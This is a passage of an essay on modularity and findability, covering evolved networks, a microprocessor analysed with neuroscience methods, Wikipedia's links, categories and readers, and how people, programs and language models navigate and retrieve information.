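Simulated evolution can test whether systems that nobody designs become modular. A program starts with random networks, copies those that perform a task best with small random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. The resulting networks are usually not modular, even when the task has separate parts.

In 2005, the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that changing the task could prevent this. They evolved logic circuits for goals that kept switching but always combined the same subproblems. For example, a circuit might first have to check whether x differs from y and z differs from w, and later whether at least one of these is true. A circuit with a separate module for each comparison only has to change how it combines the answers. Circuits that evolved under switching goals became modular, while those with a fixed goal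 did not. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) produced modules while keeping the goal fixed. They did this by penalising connections, which in a brain take up space and energy. Their networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both halves contained certain patterns. In 50 runs, the program selected networks for correct answers alone. In another 50, it also favoured short connections, but only in a quarter of the selection decisions.

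After 25,000 generations, they measured modularity by dividing each network into groups and comparing the number of connections within groups with the number expected by chance. They also tested how quickly networks with perfect scores adapted when the task changed from "both halves" to "either half", or the other way round.

| Median result, or share of runs | Correct answers only | With connection cost |
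|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt, "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt, "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best possible network at each level of modularity. Perfect networks existed at every level, so selection for correct answers alone did not favor modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest penalty for connections were modular. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) that penalizing connections also produced hierarchies. Without the penalty, networks didn't become hierarchical even when the task was.

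A high modularity score doesn't prove that each group has a separate function. Clune and colleagues tried a task that can't be divided between the left and right halves of the input, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The connection cost still raised the score, though less than on the divisible task. Even on that task, 44 per cent of the runs with a connection cost did not put the left and right inputs in separate groups.

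Changing goals don't always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks that had to keep switching between targets. Modularity didn't increase for any combination of settings, even when only half of the target changed. Natural selection may therefore need particular kinds of change or network to produce modules this way.

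### Studying a microprocessor like a brain

Even when a system has modules, researchers may fail to find them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip as a hierarchy of modules that a student can learn one at a time. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of the arithmetic unit, which works alongside registers that store numbers and a decoder that interprets instructions.

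Other researchers had already photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They recorded every transistor while the chip started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Neuroscientists do something similar when they study brain damage, and AI researchers call it ablation when they do it to a network. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and disabling some others stopped only one. These last transistors perform simple operations such as addition. A transistor that carries a digit could appear to be specific to *Donkey Kong* if only that game needed the carry while starting up.

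The other methods found real patterns but not the way the chip works:

- The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show was directly involved in setting it.
- The average activity of different regions had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation.
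- A test of whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results. In *Pitfall*, it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method that reduces all the activity to six components picked out the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing. It did not show what the chip does with either.

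The chip can be divided into parts, but these methods failed to find them even with complete data. Researchers who look for modules in a brain or a neural network and find none therefore have only weak evidence that none exist. The tuned transistors show that researchers can also make the opposite mistake of thinking a part represents something unrelated to it.

Jonas and Kording point out that their choice of behaviour made the task harder, because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. If they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, disabling transistors would have revealed more. They also set a high standard for understanding, an explanation like one in an engineering textbook. They accept that disabling a larger component, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might show roughly where a function is, but they don't count that as understanding.

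### From small systems to large ones

The 14-value automaton is a small system, but one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that irreducible systems are unpredictable at every level. Irreducibility alone therefore doesn't show that a large system is unpredictable at every level. Israeli and Goldenfeld's high success rate with the 256 elementary rules doesn't generalize in the same way, because those rules are not a sample of natural systems. Each rule also applies the same eight bits everywhere, while a living cell contains thousands of different proteins and a trained network has different weights in every layer. The reason Israeli and Goldenfeld give for their success rate may not apply to either.

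Simulated evolution may make organisms look less modular than they are. The LessWrong post *Evolution of Modularity* contrasts the tangled designs that simulations usually produce with real organisms, in which parts of proteins keep working when biologists attach them to other proteins, and changing certain genes can give a fly legs where its antennae should be. Real evolution evidently has some pressure towards modules that the basic simulations leave out. Connection costs or changing goals could supply that pressure, but Clune and colleagues note that nobody knows how many natural environments change in a way that would produce modules.

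Large size can also make a system easier to predict. A room contains about 10²⁷ air molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But the fraction in the left half of the room typically stays within a few parts in a hundred trillion of one half, because the molecules are interchangeable and move almost independently. Averaging the activity of the chip's transistors revealed so little about the chip because transistors are not interchangeable and do not act independently. Knowing that a system has billions of parts is therefore not enough to tell whether averages will describe it well.

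## How Wikipedia is organised and how readers move through it

Wikipedia is much larger than any of these simulated systems, and nobody has a complete set of rules for how it grows. But anyone can download its articles and count the links between them, and its servers record which pages people open, so researchers can measure how it is arranged and how people use that arrangement. Wikipedia's editors rely on three devices that are much older than computers: a tree of subjects, titles that readers can look up, and cross-references.

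### Printed encyclopedias

The *Encyclopédie*, which Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert began publishing in Paris in 1751, put its articles in alphabetical order so that readers could look up a word. It also had a chart that divided knowledge into memory, reason and imagination, and each of these into smaller branches. Many articles had the name of their branch next to the title, and cross-references led from one branch to another. The article on cannibals, for example, sent readers to those on the Eucharist, communion and the altar.

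The fifteenth edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, published in 1974, divided its volumes by purpose. One volume, the Propaedia, outlined all knowledge in ten parts. Ten volumes of short articles were for looking up facts, and nineteen volumes of long articles were for study, both in alphabetical order. The publisher expected the short articles to double as an index, but readers missed having a real one, and the publisher added one in 1985. An index lets readers find a subject by looking up a word, without already knowing where the subject belongs in an outline.

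### Links and categories

In November 2022, Wikipedia had 60 million articles in 319 languages, with 3.5 billion links between them (Arora, West and Gerlach, *Orphan Articles*, 2023). That is about 58 links per article. By this October, it had 68 million articles (InternetUA, *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії*, 2026).

The number of links per article gives a rough idea of how far apart articles are. If every article linked to 58 others at random, there would be about 11 million (58⁴) four-click routes from any article, enough to reach most of the English edition's seven million articles. Real links often lead to the same few related articles, which makes distances longer, while heavily linked articles such as "United States" make them shorter. Readers benefit from short routes only if they can find them, as was true of the people forwarding letters in Milgram's experiment.

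Editors also place articles in categories, and categories in broader categories. In October 2007, the English edition had 265,432 categories and 543,722 links between a category and a subcategory, according to *Fundamental statistical features and self-similar properties of tagged networks* (2008). The average category therefore had about two parents. In a tree, every category except the top one has exactly one parent, so turning the system into a tree would mean deleting more than half of its links. *On Type-Aware Entity Retrieval* (2017) made such a tree from over 1.16 million categories by keeping only the parent with which each category shared the most articles.

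Multiple parents are the kind of overlap that Alexander found in cities, and they do a catalogue little harm. Loops are a bigger problem, because a reader who keeps moving to broader categories can end up back at the start. In the French edition, for example, the categories for zoology and for animals each contained the other. *Wikipedia Arborification and Stratified Explicit Semantic Analysis* (2012) started from 2.8 million French pages and moved up through the categories, using one randomly chosen parent for each. About 78 per cent of the paths ended in a loop. In the English system of 2007, fewer than 2 per cent of the categories were part of a loop. The two figures are compatible, because a few loops among the broadest categories are enough to catch most of the paths that lead up to them.

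### First links and the road to philosophy

The first links in Wikipedia's articles form another hierarchy, one that nobody planned. An article's opening sentence usually explains its subject as an example of something broader, so the first link tends to lead to a more general article. The first link in "Banana" led to "Fruit", and a reader who started at "Train" and kept clicking on first links reached "Philosophy" after 11 clicks. In *Connecting every bit of knowledge*, Ibrahim, Danforth and Dodds (2016) followed these paths from every article in the English edition of November 2014.

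Such a path must either break off or start repeating, because the number of articles is finite and each has only one first link. Most of the paths ended in a single loop of seven articles, including "Existence" and "Consciousness", and entered it through "Philosophy", though they could have ended in thousands of separate loops. Ibrahim and colleagues counted 7.37 million paths that entered the loop this way, compared with about 30,000 for the article in second place. Their totals include redirects and don't all add up, but the gap is far too large for this to matter. Few of the paths reached "Philosophy" directly, as it was the first link on only 581 pages, compared with 80,249 for "United States".

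The route to philosophy through first links is easily changed, since one edit to the opening of a very general article can divert millions of paths. By April 2016, the group of articles around "Philosophy" had changed to include "Ancient Greece" and "Indo-European Languages". The route also depends on the language. *Cultural Structures of Knowledge from Wikipedia Networks of First Links* (2017) compared several editions and argues that culture influences how their first links are arranged. Some first links, such as the one from "Bob Dylan" to one of his songs, do not lead to a more general topic.

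Readers show no special interest in the top of this hierarchy. In October 2015, "Philosophy" had about 240,000 views and "Halloween" had 2.8 million. A good hierarchy should work this way, because someone who wants to know about bananas shouldn't need to read about philosophy first.

### Articles that nothing links to

Readers cannot reach some articles by following links from other articles in the same language. In November 2022, 8.8 million articles, or 14.7 per cent, were orphans, meaning that they had no such incoming links. The rate was 5 per cent in English, 50 per cent in Vietnamese and 78 per cent in Egyptian Arabic. Only about 0.5 per cent of articles had no outgoing links. Arora and colleagues suggest that orphans are more common because an editor can add outgoing links by editing the article itself, but to rescue an orphan, the editor has to find another article that ought to mention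 it. How easily readers find an article therefore depends on the rest of the encyclopedia, even if its text is self-contained.

Arora and colleagues compared each of 36,707 orphans that gained a link in November 2022 with the same article in another language, where it was still an orphan. Gaining links, usually just one, raised page views by 6.5 per cent. Articles that became orphans lost 13 per cent of their views. Both changes came from readers who clicked on links within Wikipedia.

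### The map equation

Categories record how editors think articles belong together. Links can suggest a different grouping, and the map equation is a way to find it. Rosvall and Bergstrom (2007), in *Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure*, imagine someone who wanders through a network by following links at random, and ask how short a report of every step could be. Different regions of the network can reuse the same short codes for their places, just as many American cities have a Main Street, so the report has to name the region only when the walker enters a new one. If the walker tends to stay in one region for a long time, this makes the report shorter than giving every place its own code. The best division into modules is the one that makes the report shortest.

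For a division M into m modules, the average number of bits per step is

L(M) = q H(Q) + p₁H(P₁) + … + pₘH(Pₘ).

Here q is the chance that the walker changes module at any step, and H(Q) is the average length of a module's name. For module i, pᵢ is the fraction of steps the walker spends there plus the chance of leaving it, because the report includes a signal for each exit. H(Pᵢ) is the average length of the codes for that module's places and its exit. Each H is an entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where the p's are the relative frequencies of the codes. The entropy is the shortest average length any code can achieve.

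Six articles, A to F, might be joined by seven two-way links. A, B and C all link to one another, as do D, E and F, and the seventh link joins C to D. Rosvall, Axelsson and Bergstrom (2009) explain in *The map equation* that a random walker in such a network visits each place in proportion to its number of links. The seven links have 14 ends, so the walker spends 3/14 of the time at C, 3/14 at D and 2/14 at each of the others.

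If the modules are ABC and DEF, the walker changes module whenever it crosses the link between C and D, which happens at one step in seven. The two module names are equally common, so a name takes one bit. Each module has pᵢ = 7/14 + 1/14 = 8/14, and the codes for its three places and its exit occur in the ratio 2 : 2 : 3 : 1, which gives an entropy of 1.906 bits. In total,

L = 1/7 × 1 + 2 × 8/14 × 1.906 ≈ 2.32 bits per step.

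Other divisions give longer reports:

| Division | Naming modules | Places and exits | Total bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 0 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| ABC, DEF | 0.14 | 2.18 | 2.32 |
| ABCD, EF | 0.29 | 2.64 | 2.93 |
| Six modules | 2.56 | 2.00 | 4.56 |

Moving D into the wrong module is worse than not dividing the network, so the equation also gives a reason to leave a network whole when no division shortens the report.

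Rosvall and Bergstrom applied the method to 6.4 million citations among 6,128 scientific journals in 2004, and it found 88 modules. The walker spent 26 per cent of its time in molecular biology, which had 723 journals, and 0.064 per cent in the study of friction, which had seven. They left out *Science*, *Nature* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* because these publish papers from many fields and would make the fields look more closely connected than they are for most readers. This is sensible for a map of specialities, but it removes the kind of shared part that most reduces near-decomposability.

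A later version allows modules inside modules. Rosvall and Bergstrom (2010), in *Multilevel compression of random walks on networks reveals hierarchical organization*, applied it to 7,940 journals and found four large disciplines containing more than 100 fields. The walker moved from one discipline to another in only about one step in a hundred. But the extra levels shortened the report by 1.6 per cent compared with a single layer. The saving was 36 per cent for California's roads, about 15 per cent for two collections of web pages, and zero for a roundworm's nerve cells. So science, judged by its citations, divides well into parts, but most of the benefit comes from the first division.

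*Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (2026) found 19 communities in a network of 104,000 Wikipedia articles with 14 million links. An older comparison suggests that such communities need not match Wikipedia's categories. In *Taxonomy and clustering in collaborative systems*, Capocci, Rao and Caldarelli (2007) applied another random-walk method to some of the smaller language editions of September 2007, and set it to produce about as many clusters as there were categories. The clusters and categories had nearly the same size distribution, but they often contained different articles, and their agreement varied greatly between editions.

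Part of any disagreement may come from the method. The map equation favours tightly knit groups, according to *Markov dynamics as a zooming lens for multiscale community detection* (2011), and *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection* (2014) notes that it breaks up long chains. For example, the map equation might split a series of articles on successive years in Scottish history, even though readers would see them as one group. Its modules are regions that a random walker seldom leaves, which makes them candidates for near-decomposability, but a reader might still need an article from one module to understand an article in another.

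### What readers do

Real readers browse very differently from random walkers. *A Large-Scale Characterization of How Readers Browse Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Gerlach and colleagues, 2021) analyses four weeks of server logs from the English edition in March 2021. The logs contained 6.5 billion page views after the researchers removed known bots and logged-in readers.

| Where the reader came from | Share of page views |
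|---|---|
| Search engine | 47.7% |
| Another article | 35.7% |
| No recorded origin | 12.9% |
| Wikipedia's main page | 1.1% |
| Other websites | 1.0% |
| Category page | 0.4% |
| Wikipedia's own search page | 0.3% |
| Subject portal | 0.02% |

About one view in 240 came from category pages and portals, Wikipedia's nearest equivalent to the Propaedia. Links between articles accounted for more than a third of all views, so readers do use the cross-references. About 7 per cent of the views in that row didn't match any link in the article and probably came from the drop-down menu in Wikipedia's search box.

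Piccardi and colleagues found that between 68 and 78 per cent of Wikipedia sessions consisted of a single page, depending on how they defined a session, although tens of millions had ten pages or more. Sessions that began with an article about a film tended to be longer than those that began with one about chemistry or mathematics. When readers opened a second article within an hour, they reached it from outside Wikipedia about 35 per cent of the time, usually through a search engine. Among readers who searched for a second article within ten seconds of opening the first, 56 per cent could have followed a link to it from the first.

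Earlier studies found that readers prefer links near the top of an article, links to similar subjects, and links to less central articles. According to Piccardi and colleagues, readers move away from central articles mainly at the first click, perhaps because so many sessions begin at popular pages. Readers were also more likely to stop clicking at articles that were low in quality or had few links. Simulated readers who clicked at random ended up at the most central articles within a few steps, but real readers did not. A random walk is therefore a poor model of how people read Wikipedia, though it is still a reasonable way to describe how the articles are connected.

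### Readers who get their answer from an AI

In the last few years, many people have started to get Wikipedia's content without opening Wikipedia. One source is Google's AI Overviews, which are answers that a language model writes from web pages and that appear above the search results. They became standard for users in the United States in May 2024, but in the European Union only from early 2025. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this delay to estimate the effect of AI Overviews on visits to Wikipedia. They compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with those to the German articles on the same subjects, from December 2023 to December 2024.

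Average monthly visits to the English articles fell 15.7 per cent after the launch, while visits to the German ones fell 10.8 per cent. The English articles therefore lost about 5.5 per cent relative to the German ones (0.843 / 0.892 ≈ 0.945), and 4.8 per cent relative to French ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

The effect on people who saw an AI Overview was probably larger, because only about 40 per cent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed the Overviews for only some searches. The data stop at the end of 2024, so they don't cover the much wider use of AI answers since then. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a reduction of about 15 per cent, apparently from an earlier version of the same research. Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals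 About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

Visits to Wikipedia can fall without people using its content less. When an AI program finds and reads a Wikipedia article to answer someone's question, that person has used the article without seeing its links or categories, and does not appear in Wikipedia's logs as a reader.

### Use without understanding

Wikipedia's logs don't show whether a reader understood an article. One person might copy the boiling point of ethanol from an article into a worksheet, another might read the same article and work out why distillation separates alcohol from water, and a third might be baffled and give up. If all three came from Google and then left, the logs would contain three identical sessions of one page. Long sessions are no better as evidence of understanding. *Navigating Knowledge* (Piccardi and West, 2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's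 readers, reports that bored people tend to have long sessions and move quickly between articles, while people who want to learn about a subject spend more time on a few pages.

The many single-page sessions are still weak evidence that articles are useful on their own. If most articles were useless without five others, readers would probably open more articles per session or stop coming. But a reader needs much less from an article to look up a fact than to understand its subject, and the logs don't show which the reader was doing.

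They also can't show that Wikipedia's hierarchy is what makes it searchable. If someone deleted every category and shuffled the articles, a search engine could still find every article containing the word "ethanol". Links may help indirectly, because PageRank, Google's original ranking method, scores a page partly by the links that lead to it. But keyword search depends mainly on people having written the articles in words that other people know to search for, and a neural network's weights contain no such words.

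To find out how much the categories or links help people find things, researchers would have to hide them from some readers and give everyone the same search tasks. To test understanding as well, they would have to ask questions that nobody could answer by copying a sentence from the page.

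## Experiments on finding things with people and language models

Researchers can seldom tell from Wikipedia's logs what a reader was looking for. They can avoid this problem by giving people a target. In a popular game, players start at one Wikipedia article and have to reach another by clicking links, without a search box. Computer programs can play too, so researchers can change what the searcher knows while keeping the encyclopedia the same.

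### People in the link game

West and Leskovec's *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (2012) analysed more than 30,000 finished games of Wikispeedia, which uses a school edition of Wikipedia with about 4,600 articles and 120,000 links. One player had to follow links from the article on the dik-dik, a small antelope, to the one on Albert Einstein. The player clicked on "Water", "Electron" and "Atom", found no link to Einstein, went back to "Electron" and reached Einstein through "Quantum mechanics".

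| | Median clicks | Mean clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible path | 3 | 2.9 |
| Players' path, leaving out detours they undid | 4 | 4.9 |
| All clicks, including going back | 5 | 5.8 |
| All clicks if nobody had given up (estimate) | 6 | 8.9 |

Players abandoned 54 per cent of the games they started, with about a 10 per cent chance of giving up at each step. The last row of the table corrects for this, because the abandoned games would mostly have been long.

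Most players began by going to a hub, an article with many links. The starting article had about 30 links on average, and the first click led to one with 80 to 100. After that, players moved to articles with fewer links and more and more words in common with the target. In long games, they stayed at the same distance from the target for a while before getting closer. They often used geography to connect subjects. When the target was not a geographical article, about a fifth of the articles near the end of the path were geographical.

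West and Leskovec also checked whether Wikipedia has the mix of short and long links that Kleinberg's theorem calls for. For a given article, they ranked all other articles by how similar their text was to its own. The chance of a link was roughly inversely proportional to rank, which is close to what fast search requires, although there were slightly too few links between very different subjects.

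A player who makes five clicks sees a few hundred link titles on the way, far fewer than the 4,600 articles. Someone with an alphabetical list of the articles could find the target in about a dozen comparisons, so links are a workable but fairly slow substitute for an index.

### Programs that understand nothing

People might succeed at this game because they know that electrons belong to physics and that Einstein was a physicist. *Automatic Versus Human Navigation in Information Networks* (West and Leskovec, 2012) tested whether such knowledge is necessary with programs that lacked it. One program counted the words that each linked article shared with the target, giving more weight to rare words, and moved to the article with the highest score. Other programs learned from practice how to combine this score with a few other numbers, such as the article's number of links.

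On 1,200 tasks that people had also played, people needed twice as many clicks as the shortest path, and the best program needed about 1.5 times as many. The program finished 75 per cent of the tasks within four clicks, and people finished 30 per cent. Even when the target was one click away, people chose the link to it only 83 per cent of the time, perhaps because they were following a plan and skimmed past it. A program that always went to the article with the most links needed 20 times as many clicks as the shortest path.

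The programs had an advantage over players because their scores used the full text of every linked article, while players saw only the link. But the programs got completely lost more often. West and Leskovec estimated that if nobody had been able to give up, people would have finished more of the tasks than the programs by about the ninth click.

A program that only counts words can navigate an encyclopedia without understanding any of it, so success in the link game is evidence only that the encyclopedia can be navigated.

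### Searching with a hierarchy as a map

In *Exploring Differences and Similarities between Hierarchical Decentralized Search and Human Navigation*, Trattner, Singer and colleagues gave a program a tree of articles as a map. At each step, the program moved to the linked article with the fewest branches between it and the target in the tree. The search failed if the program came back to an article it had already visited. The group built three such trees for the full English Wikipedia and ran the program on about 154,500 games that people had won.

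| Source of the tree | Games won | Average clicks in games won |
|---|---|---|
| Links between articles | 93% | 3.7 |
| Tags that web users gave to articles | 70% | 21.3 |
| Wikipedia's category labels | 32% | 4.2 |

The people had taken 6.1 clicks on average. Trattner and colleagues computed a new tree by placing each article under another that had similar labels, instead of using Wikipedia's category system as editors arranged it. The table is therefore only weak evidence that Wikipedia's categories are a poor guide to its links. The tree made from links also had an advantage, because the program had to travel along those same links.

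*Models of human navigation in information networks based on decentralized search* (Helic, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2013) compares a program of this kind with people, using data from almost 800,000 games, of which people won more than 250,000. The program behaved like the winners only if it sometimes clicked at random. In the version that matched best, people explore in 15 to 20 per cent of their clicks, mostly early on, and follow their sense of direction in the rest. A person's mental map of knowledge seems good enough to search with, but it has gaps.

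### Language models in the link game

Language models have read Wikipedia during training, so they should be good at guessing which articles link to which. Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, tested more than 20 of them on a network of 549,232 articles. The model saw the titles of the current article, the target, the articles it had visited and up to 50 links, and had 30 clicks to reach the target. The success rates depended heavily on the length of the shortest path:

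| Model | 3–4 clicks | 5–6 clicks | 7–8 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96% | 70% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 60% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 57% | 16% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85% | 39% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 9% | 0% |

Apart from the two Llamas, these were leading models in early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Like people, they usually went to a hub first. Their most common failure was returning to articles they had already visited. In one game, Gemini 3 had to get from a genus of ladybirds to Rojhuwas, a village in India. It reached the right district within eight clicks, then spent most of the remaining 22 switching between the articles on two nearby towns, because neither showed a link to the village. Gemini 3 revisited an article in 86 per cent of the hardest games, and it won about a tenth of those and all of the rest.

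Going in circles may be a result of being lost as well as a cause, since a searcher who is already lost has more time to repeat a step. But a simple rule against it helps. *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (Ebrahimi, Fuhrman and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that always chose the link whose title was closest in meaning to the target's and was not allowed to return to an article. It reached the target every time in a large part of Wikipedia.

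The game is harder on the full encyclopedia. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (Hickey, Knight and Bishop, 2026) tested models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on all 6.9 million English articles. The start and target were chosen at random, and 100 steps were allowed, without repeats. GPT-4o won 71 per cent of its games, a small program that compares meanings won 53 per cent, and one that compares words won 47 per cent. Nine human volunteers played 109 games, with a limit of ten minutes per game. They succeeded about as often as the best models but took fewer steps. In the games it won, GPT-4o took about 22 more steps than the shortest path.

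The pattern of the models' extra steps looked as if each game depended on one lucky click that was equally likely at every step, while the people's pattern looked more like progress through several stages. With so few human games, this is only a hint, but it suggests that these models often wandered until they came across a useful article.

Ziomek and colleagues made their version easier by showing the model only the 50 links closest to the target when an article had more than 50. When they kept only the best link and chose the other 49 at random, most of the models they retested did about as well as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 53 to 33 per cent on the middle group of targets. Real articles on large subjects have hundreds of links, and nobody removes the unhelpful ones.

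### Flat search and trees of summaries

Outside games, people and language models rarely need to travel from link to link. Most systems that look things up in a large collection of text use flat search, in which every passage is a candidate from the start:

1. A program cuts the collection into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. A neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Its training gives passages with similar meanings similar lists.
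3. The same network turns the question into a list of the same length.
4. The program scores each passage by multiplying its numbers by the question's, position by position, and adding the results. It returns the passages with the highest scores.

Comparing the question with each of ten million passages is slow, so many systems link each embedding to some near neighbours and a few distant ones, and follow these links towards the question. This is a small-world network of the kind Kleinberg studied, except that a program builds it to be searchable.

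RAPTOR, which researchers at Stanford published in 2024, organises passages into a tree of summaries, somewhat like a library catalogue. It groups passages with similar embeddings and has a language model summarise each group. It then groups and summarises the summaries, and repeats this until only a few are left. To search the tree, the program compares the question with the top summaries, chooses the closest matches, and does the same at each level below them until it reaches the original passages.

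RAPTOR also tested flat search over the summaries and passages from every level together, which worked better than going down the tree. A wrong choice near the top of the tree excludes everything below it, as following a wrong label in a catalogue would. Flat search can find a passage even if the summary above it doesn't mention it. The summaries were still useful as additional text to find.

GraphRAG, which Microsoft published in the same year, is for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. A language model lists the people, places and other things in the text and the relations between them. A program divides the resulting network into communities at several levels, and the model summarises each one. To answer a question, the model writes a partial answer from every summary at a chosen level, then combines them. On broad questions, another language model usually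 judged these answers more comprehensive than those from flat search. Because the method uses summaries of the whole collection for each answer, it is not a quick way to find one part.

Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared these designs in 2025, using the same language model to write the answers. Flat search with a strong embedding model averaged about 57 out of 100 across seven sets of questions, compared with about 49 for RAPTOR and about 50 for GraphRAG. Their own system, HippoRAG 2, which combines flat search with links between facts, scored about 60. Most of the questions asked for specific facts, which favours flat search. A hierarchy evidently isn't necessary for such questions, and a poor one can make the results worse.

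### What one list of numbers cannot do

Flat search has a mathematical limit. Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers, and that four documents have the embeddings

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0), D = (0, −1).

A and C add up to (0, 0), and so do B and D. For any question q, the scores of A and C therefore have the same sum as those of B and D:

q·A + q·C = q·B + q·D.

So A and C can't both score higher than both of the others, and no question can return exactly those two. Moving the documents only changes which combination is impossible.

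Longer lists of numbers allow more combinations. In a large collection, being able to return every possible set of k documents takes at least 2k numbers per embedding. In exact arithmetic, 2k is also enough. For pairs, a designer could give document number t the embedding (t, t², t³, t⁴). To return documents a and b, the question uses the coefficients of

−(t − a)²(t − b)²,

leaving out the constant term, which would change every score equally. This expression is zero for a and b and negative for every other document, so those two come first.

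Four numbers would therefore be enough to return any pair from a collection of any size, but for the millionth document the last of them is 10²⁴, and tiny rounding errors would ruin the ranking. In 2025, Orion Weller and colleagues studied realistic embeddings and proved a general lower bound on how long embeddings must be for a given table of questions and correct documents. They then adjusted embeddings directly to return every pair, without requiring them to represent text. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 512 numbers per embedding stop being enough at about 500,000 documents, and 4,096 at about 250 million. These estimates reflect how well the adjustment procedure works and are not strict limits, since exact arithmetic would need only four numbers.

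The same researchers built a test called LIMIT to check whether real embedding models have this problem. It has 50,000 short documents about what imaginary people like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each question has two correct documents. These all come from a group of 46, so the questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. The embedding models found less than 20 per cent of the correct documents, even when they could return 100 for each question. Keyword search, an older method, found more than 90 per cent because it keeps a separate score for every word, which gives it many thousands of dimensions.

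When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents at once, it answered every question correctly, so the questions are easy. The documents contained all the information needed, in sentences that make sense alone, but the index failed to find it. Embedding search works much better in ordinary use, because people seldom ask questions that cover every possible pair of documents.

### Finding passages and combining them

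A system can also find the right passages and still get the answer wrong. In 2024, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues published FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each need between two and 15 Wikipedia articles. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, with different amounts of help:

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No articles | 41% |
| Four articles from a keyword search | 47% |
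| Articles from several rounds of searching | 66% |
| All the necessary articles | 73% |

Replacing a single search with perfect retrieval raised the score by 26 percentage points, so about half of the errors came from not finding the articles. The other half remained when the model had all the articles it needed. Some of those questions involve arithmetic or comparing dates, so these errors don't show that the articles are hard to understand separately.

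Oolong, a test that Amanda Bertsch and colleagues published in 2025, measures how well language models answer questions about how often something occurs in a long text. To answer, a model has to make a simple judgement about each of many pieces of the text and then count or compare the results. On texts of 128,000 tokens (roughly 100,000 words), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50 per cent.

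As with the shoebox of receipts, a patient person could go through these texts piece by piece and keep a tally. But searching for a few relevant passages cannot answer the question, because every piece is relevant. So poor results on such tests are not evidence that the material cannot be divided into parts.

### Searching without human-written labels

Almost all of these searches depend on human-written words, which a neural network's weights lack, so their success is weak evidence of how easily anyone could search a network. Success also depends on how much text is available. In one of Hickey and colleagues' tests, a small embedding model won 53 per cent of its games when it could read the opening of each linked article, but 17 per cent when it could read only the titles.

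The tree that Trattner and colleagues built from links comes closest to an exception. Their method only counts the links into and out of each article and ignores the words, and the program that used the tree won 93 per cent of its games. People had placed those links because they understood the articles, but the search itself needed no labels. Something similar might work in a neural network if its connections have a suitable pattern. A program can also build a searchable index from any set of number lists, including records of a network's activity.

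All the searchers in these experiments, however, knew what their target was, and the program with the tree also knew where in the tree to find it. Interpretability researchers usually start from a behaviour and have no such target. They can search an index for the parts whose activity most resembles a given example, but the resulting list doesn't include what any of them does. To search for "the part that handles dates", someone first has to describe the parts in words, and the search can't be more reliable than those descriptions.

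## Knowledge bases and software built in modules, and the objection that knowledge is holistic

Finding the right passage quickly is of little use if it makes sense only together with everything else. Holists about knowledge think beliefs are roughly like this, because the evidence for any one belief depends on many others, perhaps all of them. If the strongest form of holism were true, nobody could divide a large body of knowledge into modules, however good the index.

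### Beliefs that face the evidence together

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body". A scientific hypothesis usually predicts something only when combined with other assumptions, so if the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of those assumptions may be wrong.

In *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, Verhaegh illustrates this with two planets. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. The calculation also relied on their telescopes, their mathematics and the list of known planets. They kept the law and added an unseen planet to the list, which led them to Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its calculated orbit, but in that case physicists eventually replaced Newton's law with Einstein's theory.

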